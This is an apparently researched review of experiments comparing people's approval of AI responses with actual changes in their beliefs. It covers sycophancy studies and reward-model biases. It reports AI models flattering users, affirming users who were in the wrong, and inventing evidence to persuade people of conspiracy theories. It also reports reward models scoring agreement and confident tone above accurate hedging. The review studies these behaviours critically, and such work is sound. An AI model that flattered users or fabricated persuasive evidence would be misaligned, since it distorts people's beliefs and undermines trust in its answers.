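People tend to judge evidence more favourably when it supports what they already think, which is called biased evaluation or biased assimilation. This bias clearly affects ratings, but that doesn't show that it also prevents people from being influenced. Low ratings from opponents are a fair sign that an argument failed if those opponents also ignore it or become more opposed, but the ratings are misleading if the opponents shift a little towards it anyway.

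Political scientists use the term "parallel updating" when people on both sides of an issue change their views in the same direction by about the same amount. It can coexist with biased evaluation, as an invented example shows. Four city residents read an argument for a new tram line. They rate their support for the line from 0 to 100 before and after reading, and rate the argument on the same scale.

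| | Support before | Support after | Change | Rating of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shopkeeper on the route** | 80 | 85 | +5 | 78 |
| **Student** | 70 | 77 | +7 | 70 |
| **Taxi driver** | 30 | 37 | +7 | 35 |
| **Resident who dreads the building work** | 20 | 25 | +5 | 27 |

The two supporters rate the argument at 74 on average and the two opponents at 31, which is biased evaluation. Both pairs move by 6 points, which is parallel updating. The correlation between ratings and final support is above .99, while the correlation between ratings and change is exactly zero. A researcher who measured support only after the message might conclude that the people who liked the argument were the ones it persuaded. Dillard, Weber and Vail's correlation of .41 is with attitude, so some of it could have come about this way.

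The rater who believed in horned Viking helmets resembled the taxi driver, because her belief moved towards response B even though she still usually chose response A.

Many people moved towards positions they opposed after talking with an AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, so opposition doesn't make people immovable, at least in a conversation of that length. This doesn't establish parallel updating, which would require similar movement among supporters and opponents. That is hard to judge because supporters have limited room to move up the scale.

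### Distrust of the source

A reader can also mark a message down because of who wrote it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes two examples from health communication. In one, people rated AI-generated messages against vaping higher than human tweets, but labeling the messages as AI-generated lowered their ratings slightly. In the other, participants preferred AI-generated messages to ones from doctors and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until they learned who had written which, and then they rated the AI-generated messages lower.

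Labels seem to have less effect on persuasion. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which messages about public policy moved participants' views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Each participant saw a label attributing the message to an AI, a label attributing it to a human, or no label. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far participants' views moved.

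These results suggest that a label can lower people's approval of a message without making it less persuasive. The policy experiment only partly supports this, because the labels didn't significantly change how accurate people judged the messages to be either. People may care more about the source when the subject is their health. A direct test would need to show people the same labelled messages and collect both ratings and attitudes.

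Distrust can also wear off. Psychologists call it a sleeper effect when a message persuades people more after a delay than it did at first. The usual explanation is that people remember the argument for longer than they remember their reason for discounting it, such as an untrustworthy source. A simple model treats these as two effects that fade at different speeds:

$$\text{effect}(t) = m \cdot 2^{-t/h_m} - d \cdot 2^{-t/h_d}$$

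Here $m$ is the argument's initial effect, $d$ is the initial discount from distrust, and $h_m$ and $h_d$ are their half-lives. Suppose the argument initially adds 10 points and this effect halves every eight weeks, while distrust initially subtracts 8 points and this discount halves every week. The net effect is 2 points on the first day, 5.2 after a week and 6.6 after four weeks, then falls to 2.5 after sixteen. Someone who rated the message on the first day would have good reason to call it unconvincing.

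Hackenburg and colleagues found no such rise after conversations with AI. The average effects shrank over the following months. But these averages include people who had no reason to distrust the AI and so never discounted what it said. Forgetting among these people could hide a sleeper effect among those who were suspicious.

### Ratings of AI-written messages

Early research on AI persuasion often relied on ratings. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which people rated pro-vaccination messages by GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, as more persuasive and more strongly argued than official American ones. It warns that a reader can rate a message as very persuasive without changing her own position. By O'Keefe's argument, the ratings are weak evidence even of which set of messages would persuade more people.

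*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* makes the same criticism of earlier work, that people who think better of a message do not necessarily change their attitudes. The researchers therefore measured attitudes towards policies, as most later experiments have done.

The older findings may not apply directly to AI responses. Two drafts of an anti-smoking advertisement usually share a purpose, a length and a set of facts, whereas two responses to the same prompt can disagree about the answer or differ tenfold in length. Larger differences should be easier for raters to notice. They could also make ratings and persuasion disagree more often, because a long response full of claims might persuade people even if they find it tedious.

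How much people say they learned from a message does seem to track how much their attitudes change. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the two correlated at .85 for messages from an AI, although reported learning did not track changes in behaviour (−.16). This fits O'Keefe and Hoeken's finding that adding evidence is one of the few dependable ways to make a message more persuasive. Feeling informed by a message is different from judging it persuasive or preferring it, but a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will tend to reward responses that she feels taught her something. Her labels could then favour persuasive responses even if she never considers whether they changed her mind.

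## Experiments that measured ratings and beliefs in the same people

Since 2025, several research teams have measured both ratings and beliefs in experiments on AI. They randomly vary one feature of an AI's replies, such as whether the AI agrees with the user, then ask the same people what they think of the AI and the topic. If a feature raises ratings without changing beliefs, or the reverse, then approving a response and believing it must depend on at least partly different things.

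### Taking the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice about personal conflicts. They first took 2,000 online forum posts in which people described a dispute and asked whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted that all of these posters were in the wrong. The 11 AI models still affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average.

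Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effects of such replies. In two, participants imagined being the poster in one of four disputes and read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, participants chatted with an AI for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. Everyone rated from 1 to 7 how right they thought they were, how willing they were to repair the relationship and how good the AI's response was. The table gives the estimated difference between people whose AI took their side and those whose AI did not.

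| Experiment | Belief in being in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Quality of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Imagined dispute, with warm or neutral wording (804 people)** | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| **Imagined dispute, with a human or AI label (801 people)** | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| **Chat about a real conflict (800 people)** | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

When the AI took their side, participants' belief that they were right was 25% to 62% higher, and their quality ratings were about 9% to 15% higher. They also trusted the AI more and said they would be more likely to return to it. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those with a critical AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those with an affirming one.

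Approval and belief were therefore both higher with the affirming AI, but the experiments had no neutral group. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the researchers told the comparison AI in the imagined disputes to be critical but polite. The 2.07-point difference could mean that affirmation made people surer of themselves, that criticism made them less sure, or both. The ratings are also ambiguous, since participants may have rated the critical reply low without thinking the affirming one especially good. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral group would have been hard to create because people often took neutral replies as implicit approval.

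The label experiment separates approval from belief more clearly. An AI wrote every reply, but Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the reply came from another person. The human label raised quality ratings by 0.64 points and trust in the adviser's integrity by 1.09, but it did not significantly change how far participants thought they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. The earlier research on AI labels had suggested this pattern, but the evidence came from separate experiments on different messages.

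If a higher opinion of a reply made it more persuasive, the human label should have strengthened the effects of both affirming and critical replies, widening the gap in belief between the people who read them. The gap did not widen significantly. With only about 200 people for each combination of label and reply, the experiment could have missed a modest widening, but it is still good evidence that approval can rise considerably without a matching change in belief.

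### Facts and validation

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on politics with 3,285 participants. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the procedure. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were, before and after a short chat. One group talked to ordinary GPT-4o, one to a version that validated their view and one to a version that questioned it. A control group chatted about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

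Chatbots that agreed with people made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, and chatbots that disagreed made them less extreme and less certain. Participants preferred the agreeing chatbots and chose to interact with them. Agreeing and disagreeing therefore each had a separate effect on these political topics, which Cheng and colleagues' design could not establish for personal conflicts.

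A chatbot that agrees with a user usually both tells her that her view is reasonable and gives her reasons for holding it. Rathje and colleagues separated these in their third experiment, with 1,183 people, by having some chatbots give facts about the topic while others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts were the main cause of the changes in how extreme and certain people's views were, while validation was the main cause of enjoyment.

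Suppose a user opposes a new airport. One reply tells her that she has clearly thought hard about it, and another lists four studies on aircraft noise. If the political results carry over, she will probably enjoy the praise more, but the studies will do more to harden her opposition. A developer who rewarded enjoyment would mainly train the model to praise users. The selective evidence is what could distort their beliefs, and the model might learn to include it for other reasons, such as raters preferring detailed answers.

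Asking raters which chatbot is fairer may not identify the sycophantic one. Rathje and colleagues' participants saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. Many of Cheng and colleagues' participants called an AI objective or honest when it had simply echoed them. In the experiment with labels, people who thought their adviser was more objective were also more affected by its sycophancy.

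Rathje and colleagues' agreeing chatbots pushed people further towards the side they already favoured, and Cheng and colleagues' affirming AI may have done the same. Wu and colleagues called this kind of adoption "reinforcement". It makes the link between ratings and belief hard to interpret. People enjoy agreement, and hearing reasons for an opinion strengthens it, so agreement can raise both ratings and conviction even if neither affects the other. To test whether people approve of responses because those responses changed their minds, researchers need participants who have not yet taken a side.

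### Equal persuasion and unequal ratings

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, such as the idea that the government controls behaviour with trails from aircraft. The researchers kept only people who put the theory's likelihood between 25 and 75 out of 100, then randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

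The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. The researchers allowed both AIs to invent evidence.

| | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Average movement towards the AI's side, out of 100** | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| **People who moved at least 40 points** | 7% | 16% |
| **Strength of the arguments, from 1 to 5** | 4.11 | 3.84 |
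| **New information, from 1 to 10** | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| **Tone, from −2 (adversarial) to 2 (collaborative)** | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The difference in average belief change was not statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were. People who heard the case for a conspiracy theory thought its arguments were stronger, although the cases for and against changed beliefs by about the same amount on average. The case against, which was rated lower, produced more of the very large changes. Participants rated the two AIs as similarly unbiased.

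Costello and colleagues suggest that people had chosen theories they found partly credible, so an AI that argued against the theory was questioning their judgement. They also suggest that a case for a conspiracy theory may seem more informative because it defies expectations. Either effect could raise a rating without making the argument more convincing.

In a repeat of the experiment with ordinary GPT-4o and 814 people, belief rose by 11.9 points when the AI argued for the conspiracy theories and fell by 12.9 points when it argued against them. People again rated the arguments in favour higher, by 0.28 standard deviations, compared with 0.33 in the first experiment. For all four experiments combined, however, the paper reports ratings 0.23 standard deviations higher for the AI that argued against the theories. This conflicts with its abstract and with the first two experiments. The combined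 figure may be an error, or the later experiments may have reversed the pattern. The claim that people rate arguments for conspiracy theories higher is therefore best supported for GPT-4o without special instructions about accuracy.

There was no control group, because in earlier experiments a conversation about something else had hardly changed people's belief in conspiracies. Since one AI argued for the theories and the other against them, any general drift in belief would exaggerate one effect and understate the other. If belief would have fallen by 1 point anyway, the true effects in the first experiment would be 14.6 points for the theories and 11.1 against, a wider gap than in the raw figures. Only a drift of several points could account for either effect.

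### Instructing the AI to be accurate

In Costello and colleagues' third experiment, with 818 people, the AI had to use only accurate and truthful arguments. In the fact-check, 5.9% of its claims in favour of conspiracy theories were rated false, compared with 22.8% for ordinary GPT-4o. Arguing for the theories raised belief by 4.6 points, down from 11.9. Arguing against them lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before.

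Part of the change came from the conversations, about 15% of the total, in which the AI did not argue for the theory. This was often because it began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the AI did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect. It could no longer invent evidence, but it could still pick suggestive facts and leave out the context. A rater who checked each sentence of such a reply might find no errors and still come away with a false belief.

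The accuracy instruction restricted what the AI could say, so it didn't depend on participants noticing bad arguments. Their ratings in the first experiment suggest that they would not have noticed, because they gave higher marks to the side with more false claims (26.5% against 11.8%).

The fourth experiment tested newer models without an accuracy instruction. When told to argue for the theories, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in them by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against them instead and lowered belief by 14 points.

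The researchers also asked these 1,272 participants to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and say how likely they would be to share it. Among people who heard the case against the theory, the share willing to post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. Among those who heard the case for it, that share rose by less than 9 points with every model. Willingness to speak publicly is therefore a separate outcome that neither ratings nor private beliefs would have predicted well, perhaps because people are more careful when their reputation is at stake.

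### An accurate assistant that people liked less

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, made several assistants from one model, GPT-5.4-mini, by varying its instructions. The accuracy-first assistant was told to judge claims on their merits, point out mistakes politely and change its position only if the user gave a good reason. The gently sycophantic assistant was told to affirm the user before raising any concern, and the strongly sycophantic one was told never to say the user was wrong. The ordinary assistant had no special instructions.

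In a test where a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the accuracy-first assistant ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary assistant, 44.7% for the gently sycophantic one and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one. On questions without such pressure, all four scored between 53% and 55%, so they differed mainly in how they responded to users.

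Two hundred people then discussed three proposals with one of the assistants: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. They rated their agreement and confidence on five-point scales before and after each discussion. Afterwards they rated the assistant.

Participants rated the accuracy-first assistant 0.71 to 0.81 points lower for respect than the other three, on a five-point scale, and 0.47 to 0.64 points lower for satisfaction. They also trusted it 0.52 points less than the ordinary assistant. The effects on opinions were less clear:

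| Assistant | Discussions in which the person's opinion changed | Opinion became stronger | Confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy-first** | 36.1% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| **Ordinary** | 37.7% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| **Gently sycophantic** | 35.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| **Strongly sycophantic** | 38.9% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between the assistants in how often opinions changed, but they did find one when they took direction into account. People who talked to the accuracy-first assistant moved 0.36 points further towards disagreeing with the proposals than people who talked to the ordinary one. The first measure counts changes regardless of direction, so if one assistant moves ten people from "agree" to "strongly agree" and another moves ten from "agree" to "neutral", both have changed ten opinions.

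The sample was also too small to reliably detect a 10-point difference in how often two assistants changed opinions, such as 32% of discussions for one and 42% for the other. With about 149 discussions per assistant, the margin of error on the gap between any two assistants is roughly 11 percentage points, and it is probably wider because each person had up to three discussions.

Changes in participants' confidence give some further evidence of an effect on belief. The odds that a participant's confidence would fall were about five times higher with the accuracy-first assistant than with the ordinary one. But the overall comparison of the four assistants narrowly missed significance once Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of outcomes they tested, and average confidence rose by similar amounts with all four. An assistant that makes some people less sure of a weakly supported opinion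 may be helping them, but on average these participants did not rate the accuracy-first assistant higher.

It is not clear why people liked the accuracy-first assistant less. Its instructions told it to disagree when necessary, but also to be brief and skip unnecessary praise, so people may have disliked its manner. Cheng and colleagues' experiment on wording is some evidence against this explanation. They varied warmth separately from agreement, and warm wording had no significant effect on quality ratings. But that experiment was about personal disputes, and its critical replies may have been gentler than the accuracy-first assistant's in both versions.

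### Advice that moves people away from their first choice

In the experiments on personal conflicts and politics, people preferred the AI that supported their existing view. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) measured choices and found something different. About 1,500 Americans each completed ten of 30 tasks, which included dividing savings between a bank account and shares, estimating a tax bill and deciding how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Many of the tasks had real money at stake.

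Participants first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending a substantial amount or sending little or nothing. For some tasks, they then made their final choice without help. For others, they talked for about three minutes to an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one, which the researchers had instructed to help people feel confident in their leaning.

The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. Of the considerations it raised, 62% supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. Conlon and Schwardmann asked whether talking to the chatbots pushed people with opposite leanings further apart, using the equation

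$$\text{choice}_i = \alpha + \beta_0 U_i + \beta_1 T_i U_i + \beta_2 T_i D_i + \epsilon_i$$

Here $U_i$ is 1 if the participant leaned towards the higher option, $D_i$ is 1 if they leaned towards the lower one, and $T_i$ is 1 if they talked with the chatbot. The gap between the two groups without AI is $\beta_0$, and the conversation changes that gap by $\beta_1 - \beta_2$. The last term, $\epsilon_i$, covers everything else that affects the choice.

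For the ordinary chatbot, $\beta_1$ was −0.113 and $\beta_2$ was 0.103, in standard deviations. On average, people who leaned high, such as those inclined to send more money to a stranger, chose lower after the conversation, and people who leaned low chose higher. The gap between the two groups was 1.03 without AI, and the chatbot reduced it by 0.216, or about a fifth. Of the 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people apart.

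The more sycophantic chatbot reduced the gap by only 0.03, which was not significantly different from zero. Users also rated it slightly lower, by 0.07 points out of 5 for usefulness and 0.03 for enjoyment. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot for a later task, although this difference was only marginally significant. Users therefore slightly preferred the chatbot that moved them further from their first inclination.

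Information may explain both results. In tasks with a correct answer, talking to the ordinary chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations, and people may have found it useful because it told them something they had overlooked. The share of supporting arguments in a conversation predicted its effect on choices better than flattery did, which fits Rathje and colleagues' finding that facts change attitudes more than validation does. GPT-5.2 got higher ratings than the older GPT-4o, by 0.18 points for usefulness, and if anything it moved people further from their leanings.

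However, people can change a choice without changing a belief. Someone may send more money to a stranger after a conversation, for example, without changing their opinion about fairness. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked how certain people were that they had made the right choice for themselves. The more sycophantic chatbot raised this certainty more than the ordinary one did, even though people gave it lower ratings. A developer would therefore have been wrong to conclude from the lower ratings that the extra flattery had no effect on people.

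### From ratings of one assistant to preference labels

The table sets out what each team varied and what happened to both outcomes.

| Study | What varied | Effect on ratings | Effect on beliefs or choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cheng and colleagues** | AI took the user's side instead of criticising | Quality 9% to 15% higher | Belief in being right 25% to 62% higher |
| **Cheng and colleagues** | Label named a human as the writer, not an AI | Quality 0.64 points higher, out of 7 | No significant effect |
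| **Rathje and colleagues** | AI agreed or disagreed about politics | People preferred the AI that agreed | Agreement made attitudes more extreme and certain, disagreement less so |
| **Rathje and colleagues** | AI gave facts or only validation | Validation drove enjoyment | One-sided facts drove extremity and certainty |
| **Costello and colleagues**, first experiment | AI argued for or against a conspiracy theory | Arguments in favour rated stronger, 4.11 against 3.84 out of 5 | Similar movement, 13.6 and 12.1 points |
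| **Naveed and Fain** | AI put accuracy first | Lower for respect and satisfaction | No significant difference in how often opinions changed, but confidence fell more often than with the ordinary AI |
| **Conlon and Schwardmann** | Ordinary chatbot became more sycophantic | Usefulness 0.07 points lower, out of 5 | Pull away from initial leanings fell from 0.22 to 0.03 standard deviations |

Most of these ratings differ from preference labels in an important way. A participant usually judged one assistant on a scale instead of choosing between two responses. Costello and colleagues' figures show how much this could matter. An advantage of 0.33 standard deviations means that if one person rates the case for a conspiracy theory and a different person rates the case against, the first rating will be higher about 59% of the time, assuming the ratings follow a bell curve:

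$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.33}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.59$$

$\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. Some of the remaining 41% will arise because one person tends to give higher marks than the other. If a single rater compared both arguments, that difference would disappear, and the case in favour might win more than 59% of the time.

But seeing both responses could also change her opinion of each. Cheng and colleagues found that the affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. She may not notice this omission if she reads only the affirming reply, but it becomes obvious beside a reply that explains why her sister was hurt, and she may then prefer the critical reply. She may also find the criticism more annoying by contrast. We can't tell from ratings of single assistants which effect is larger.

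Choices between assistants are closer to preference labels. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' study chose chatbots that agreed with them over ones that disagreed. Those in Conlon and Schwardmann's study said whether they wanted the same chatbot again, knowing that their answer might be acted on. But both choices are about future conversations, and a person could pick the more pleasant assistant for next time while admitting that the other one had just given the better answer.

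Participants were also mostly discussing their own conflicts, opinions or decisions, whereas a hired rater often judges replies to a stranger's prompt. If a reply tells the stranger he was right to skip his brother's wedding, the rater has no reason to feel flattered, so she might reward affirmation less than he would. Visitors to LMArena usually judge answers to their own questions, so the experiments are probably a better guide to their votes than to hired raters' labels.

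The averages compare only two to four kinds of assistant, which is far too few to estimate how ratings and belief change correlate across messages. They also don't show whether the people who gave the highest ratings were the ones whose beliefs moved most. Random assignment does, however, show what caused the change in each outcome.

### Do users want more sycophancy?

Cheng and colleagues report that people prefer sycophantic AI and warn that developers therefore have little reason to make models less sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann report that people do not want more sycophancy. The two teams compared different things, so their findings do not necessarily contradict each other.

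In their live chats, Cheng and colleagues compared an AI that disapproved with a sycophantic one that affirmed users about as often as leading commercial models do. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was also about as sycophantic as the models on the market, but their alternative was more sycophantic than all 54 other models they checked. Cheng and colleagues therefore compared less sycophancy than usual with the usual amount, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared the usual amount with more. Ratings could rise as sycophancy approaches the usual amount, then level off or dip as it increases further.

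Naveed and Fain's results fit this pattern, and their single experiment covers both ranges. Compared with the accuracy-first assistant, satisfaction was 0.64 points higher for the ordinary assistant, 0.47 higher for the gently sycophantic one and 0.52 higher for the strongly sycophantic one. Neither sycophantic assistant differed significantly from the ordinary one, which suggests that the ordinary assistant already agreed with people about as much as they wanted. But with around 50 people per assistant, the experiment could not have detected a difference as small as the one Conlon and Schwardmann found.

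The drop of 0.07 points from an average of about 3.5 is just 2%, and the researchers could detect it only because they had ratings of about 10,000 conversations. It is strong evidence that users don't greatly prefer extra flattery, but weak evidence that they dislike it. Participants also used both chatbots during their ten tasks, so they had a chance to notice that one agreed with everything, whereas Cheng and colleagues' participants saw only one kind of reply.

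The teams also measured different kinds of sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists several definitions in use, including agreement with false claims, endorsement of what users did in a conflict and support for their political views. Its experiments compare an affirming AI with a neutral one, and some add an AI that challenges the user, because affirmation and challenge may have separate effects. Cheng and colleagues measured whether the AI endorsed the user's actions. Conlon and Schwardmann mainly counted supporting and opposing considerations. Someone working out a tax bill has good reason to want both kinds.

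In both studies, people stayed closer to their own side after talking to the more sycophantic AI. In one, they felt more in the right about a quarrel, and in the other, they kept closer to their initial leaning. The ordinary chatbot moved people away from their leanings only when compared with having no conversation, and Cheng and colleagues had no group without a conversation.

Both claims about developers' incentives could therefore be true. If users like the present level of agreement, a company may lose approval by reducing it and has little to gain by increasing it. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects where people's identity or self-image is involved. A person who has just fallen out with a close friend might welcome more reassurance than someone choosing between savings accounts, but Cheng and colleagues did not test an AI that was more affirming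 than the ones people already use.

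## Which of the two do reward models track?

A reward model predicts approval, because its training labels record only approval. It could also unintentionally give higher scores to responses that change beliefs, if raters tend to approve of responses that change their minds. This depends on which features of a response go along with approval and whether those features also change beliefs.

### Three explanations of a high score

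Suppose a parent writes that sugar makes children hyperactive and asks for advice about a birthday party. Controlled trials have found no such effect, but many raters believe in it. One response agrees with the parent and suggests serving fruit. Another calls the claim a myth and describes trials in which neither parents nor children knew who had eaten sugar.

A rater could choose on quality, by asking which response is more accurate and useful. She could choose on prior agreement and pick the one that says what she already thought. Or persuasion could decide it, if the trials change her mind and she marks that response as better because she now believes it. Depending on which of these is most common, a reward model will learn to give high scores to good responses, to responses that match what raters already think, or to responses that convince people. The three explanations predict different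 winners:

| Two responses to the parent | Quality | Prior agreement | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms the belief, or corrects it by describing the trials (raters share the belief) | The correction | The confirmation | The correction |
| Corrects the belief in one sentence, or corrects it by describing the trials | The one with the trials | No difference | The one with the trials |
| Describes the trials accurately but drily, or confirms the belief with a vivid invented study (raters are undecided) | The accurate one | No difference | The invented study, if it moves people further |
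| Two equally convincing corrections, one much easier to read | The readable one | No difference | No difference |

In the first two rows, the better response is also the more persuasive one, because evidence makes an answer both better and more convincing. The two can differ when a falsehood is convincing or a good response convinces nobody. Real scores are probably a mixture of all three.

### Agreement with the user

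*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to find out what raters reward. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public collection of preference labels from the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, friendliness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, other things being equal.

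Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which response raters preferred, though an authoritative tone was a stronger one in some versions of the analysis. Truthful responses were also more likely to be preferred. No feature changed the chance of a response being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. One of the 23 features was whether a response made a more compelling case. This measures perceived persuasiveness rather than actual persuasion, because GPT-4 judged it from the text and nobody had recorded what the raters believed.

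A second experiment allows a better test. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. They scored three kinds of response with the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. The reward model preferred a convincing response that agreed with the user to a bare correction 95% of the time, but it usually ranked that response below a correction that explained why the user was wrong. If the scores had followed agreement alone, the explanation would have made no difference. It could have helped by making the correction better, more convincing, or both.

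A response that agrees with a user's claim may be correct, because the claim may be true. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had an AI grader judge whether each user's claim was valid as well as how far each response agreed with it. The gaps in the table are the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

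| Collection | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HH-RLHF** | Crowdworkers in the user's role | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| **Chatbot Arena** | Visitors to the website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| **Community Alignment** | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The gaps for valid factual claims could reflect a preference for quality or for agreement. The last column is more informative because agreement there makes a response worse. Chatbot Arena's visitors still strongly preferred agreement, HH-RLHF's crowdworkers weakly preferred it, and Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred disagreement. Raters evidently have no preference for being told they are right that holds across settings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a dataset full of valid claims could reward agreement for good reasons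 and still teach a model to favor agreement in general.

All of these figures concern agreement with the user, who may not share the rater's views. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) point out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that a rater may favour a response because it is kind to the user or because she shares the user's misconception. Only the second reason involves prior agreement with the response. They conjecture that labels will reward sycophancy more when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, because the user's beliefs are then the rater's beliefs. The large gap for Chatbot Arena fits this, since its visitors judge answers to their own questions, but it is weak support because the three collections also differ in their topics, instructions and responses.

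Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions to which a user had suggested a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, as they would if reward models tracked quality, but a reward model that scores agreement higher on a third of prompts is still a poor guide for a model that talks to mistaken users.

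### Confidence, length and citations

Reward models penalise doubt, even when doubt is appropriate. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that all five reward models they tested scored a wrong answer lower when it began with a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure". The hedged version ought to score higher, because it is less misleading. When they added the same kind of hedge to correct answers, the models' accuracy at choosing the correct answer over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

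Human labels are less uniform. Movva, Milli and colleagues (*What's In My Human Feedback?*, 2026) searched seven collections of human feedback for features that predicted people's choices on subjective questions, after adjusting for length. In HH-RLHF, responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question won 14 percentage points less often. Reddit users favoured definitive answers by 8 points. But in PRISM, whose conversations often concern contested topics such as abortion, responses that asserted a definite opinion won 8 points less often, and those that refused to express one won 14 points less often. Those raters apparently wanted the model to engage with the question without taking a side.

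The effect of length on reward models' choices has changed direction over time. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on school mathematics problems, pairing a wrong answer with either a concise or a padded version of the correct one. An older model chose the correct answer more often when it was padded, but several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, chose it less often when padded.

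Formatting had one of the larger effects that Movva and colleagues found, though it has no obvious connection to belief. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), responses with headings, lists and bold type had a win rate 19 percentage points higher. These are correlations, so the better models may simply have used more headings.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used an AI to rewrite responses so that they differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. It then compared the choices of four reward models with those of human raters. On average, more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. On scientific questions, for example, they tended to prefer a response that made many general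 claims to one that made a few specific ones. So a reward model can give higher scores to features that the people whose judgments it is meant to predict don't prefer.

The evidence on citations conflicts. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of votes on AI systems that search the web, found that users favoured responses with more citations, though citing Wikipedia counted slightly against a response. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons by researchers who could open the cited sources. Responses won 1.8 points more often for each standard deviation increase in the variety of their sources, but 3.5 points less often for each standard deviation increase in the number of citations. The researchers may have been less impressed by the mere presence of references. Four AI judges, which couldn't open the sources, favoured variety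 more strongly than the researchers did, with effects of 5.2 to 7.5 points.

### What changes beliefs

The features that change beliefs only partly overlap with these. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues had an AI argue against a conspiracy theory that each participant believed, and removed possible causes of persuasion from the conversations one at a time. The first experiment had 1,290 participants, who on average rated their theory's likelihood at 82 out of 100.

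The standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points. An AI told to inform people rather than persuade them lowered it about as much (11.6 points), even though it made much less effort to build rapport. Presenting the conversation as a debate made no detectable difference either. But when the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. That AI built as much rapport as the standard one and told more stories, but it made only 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

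An analysis of what the AI wrote gave a similar result. Rebutting claims with facts and citing sources were associated with larger reductions in belief, by 4.9 and 3.2 points per standard deviation. Rapport, stories and appeals to empathy had no clear association with belief change. The experiment could detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points or so between versions, so rapport may still help a little. "Facts" here also covers several things, including specific claims, sources and reasoning, which the researchers did not test separately.

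| Feature | Approval | Belief or attitude change |
|---|---|---|
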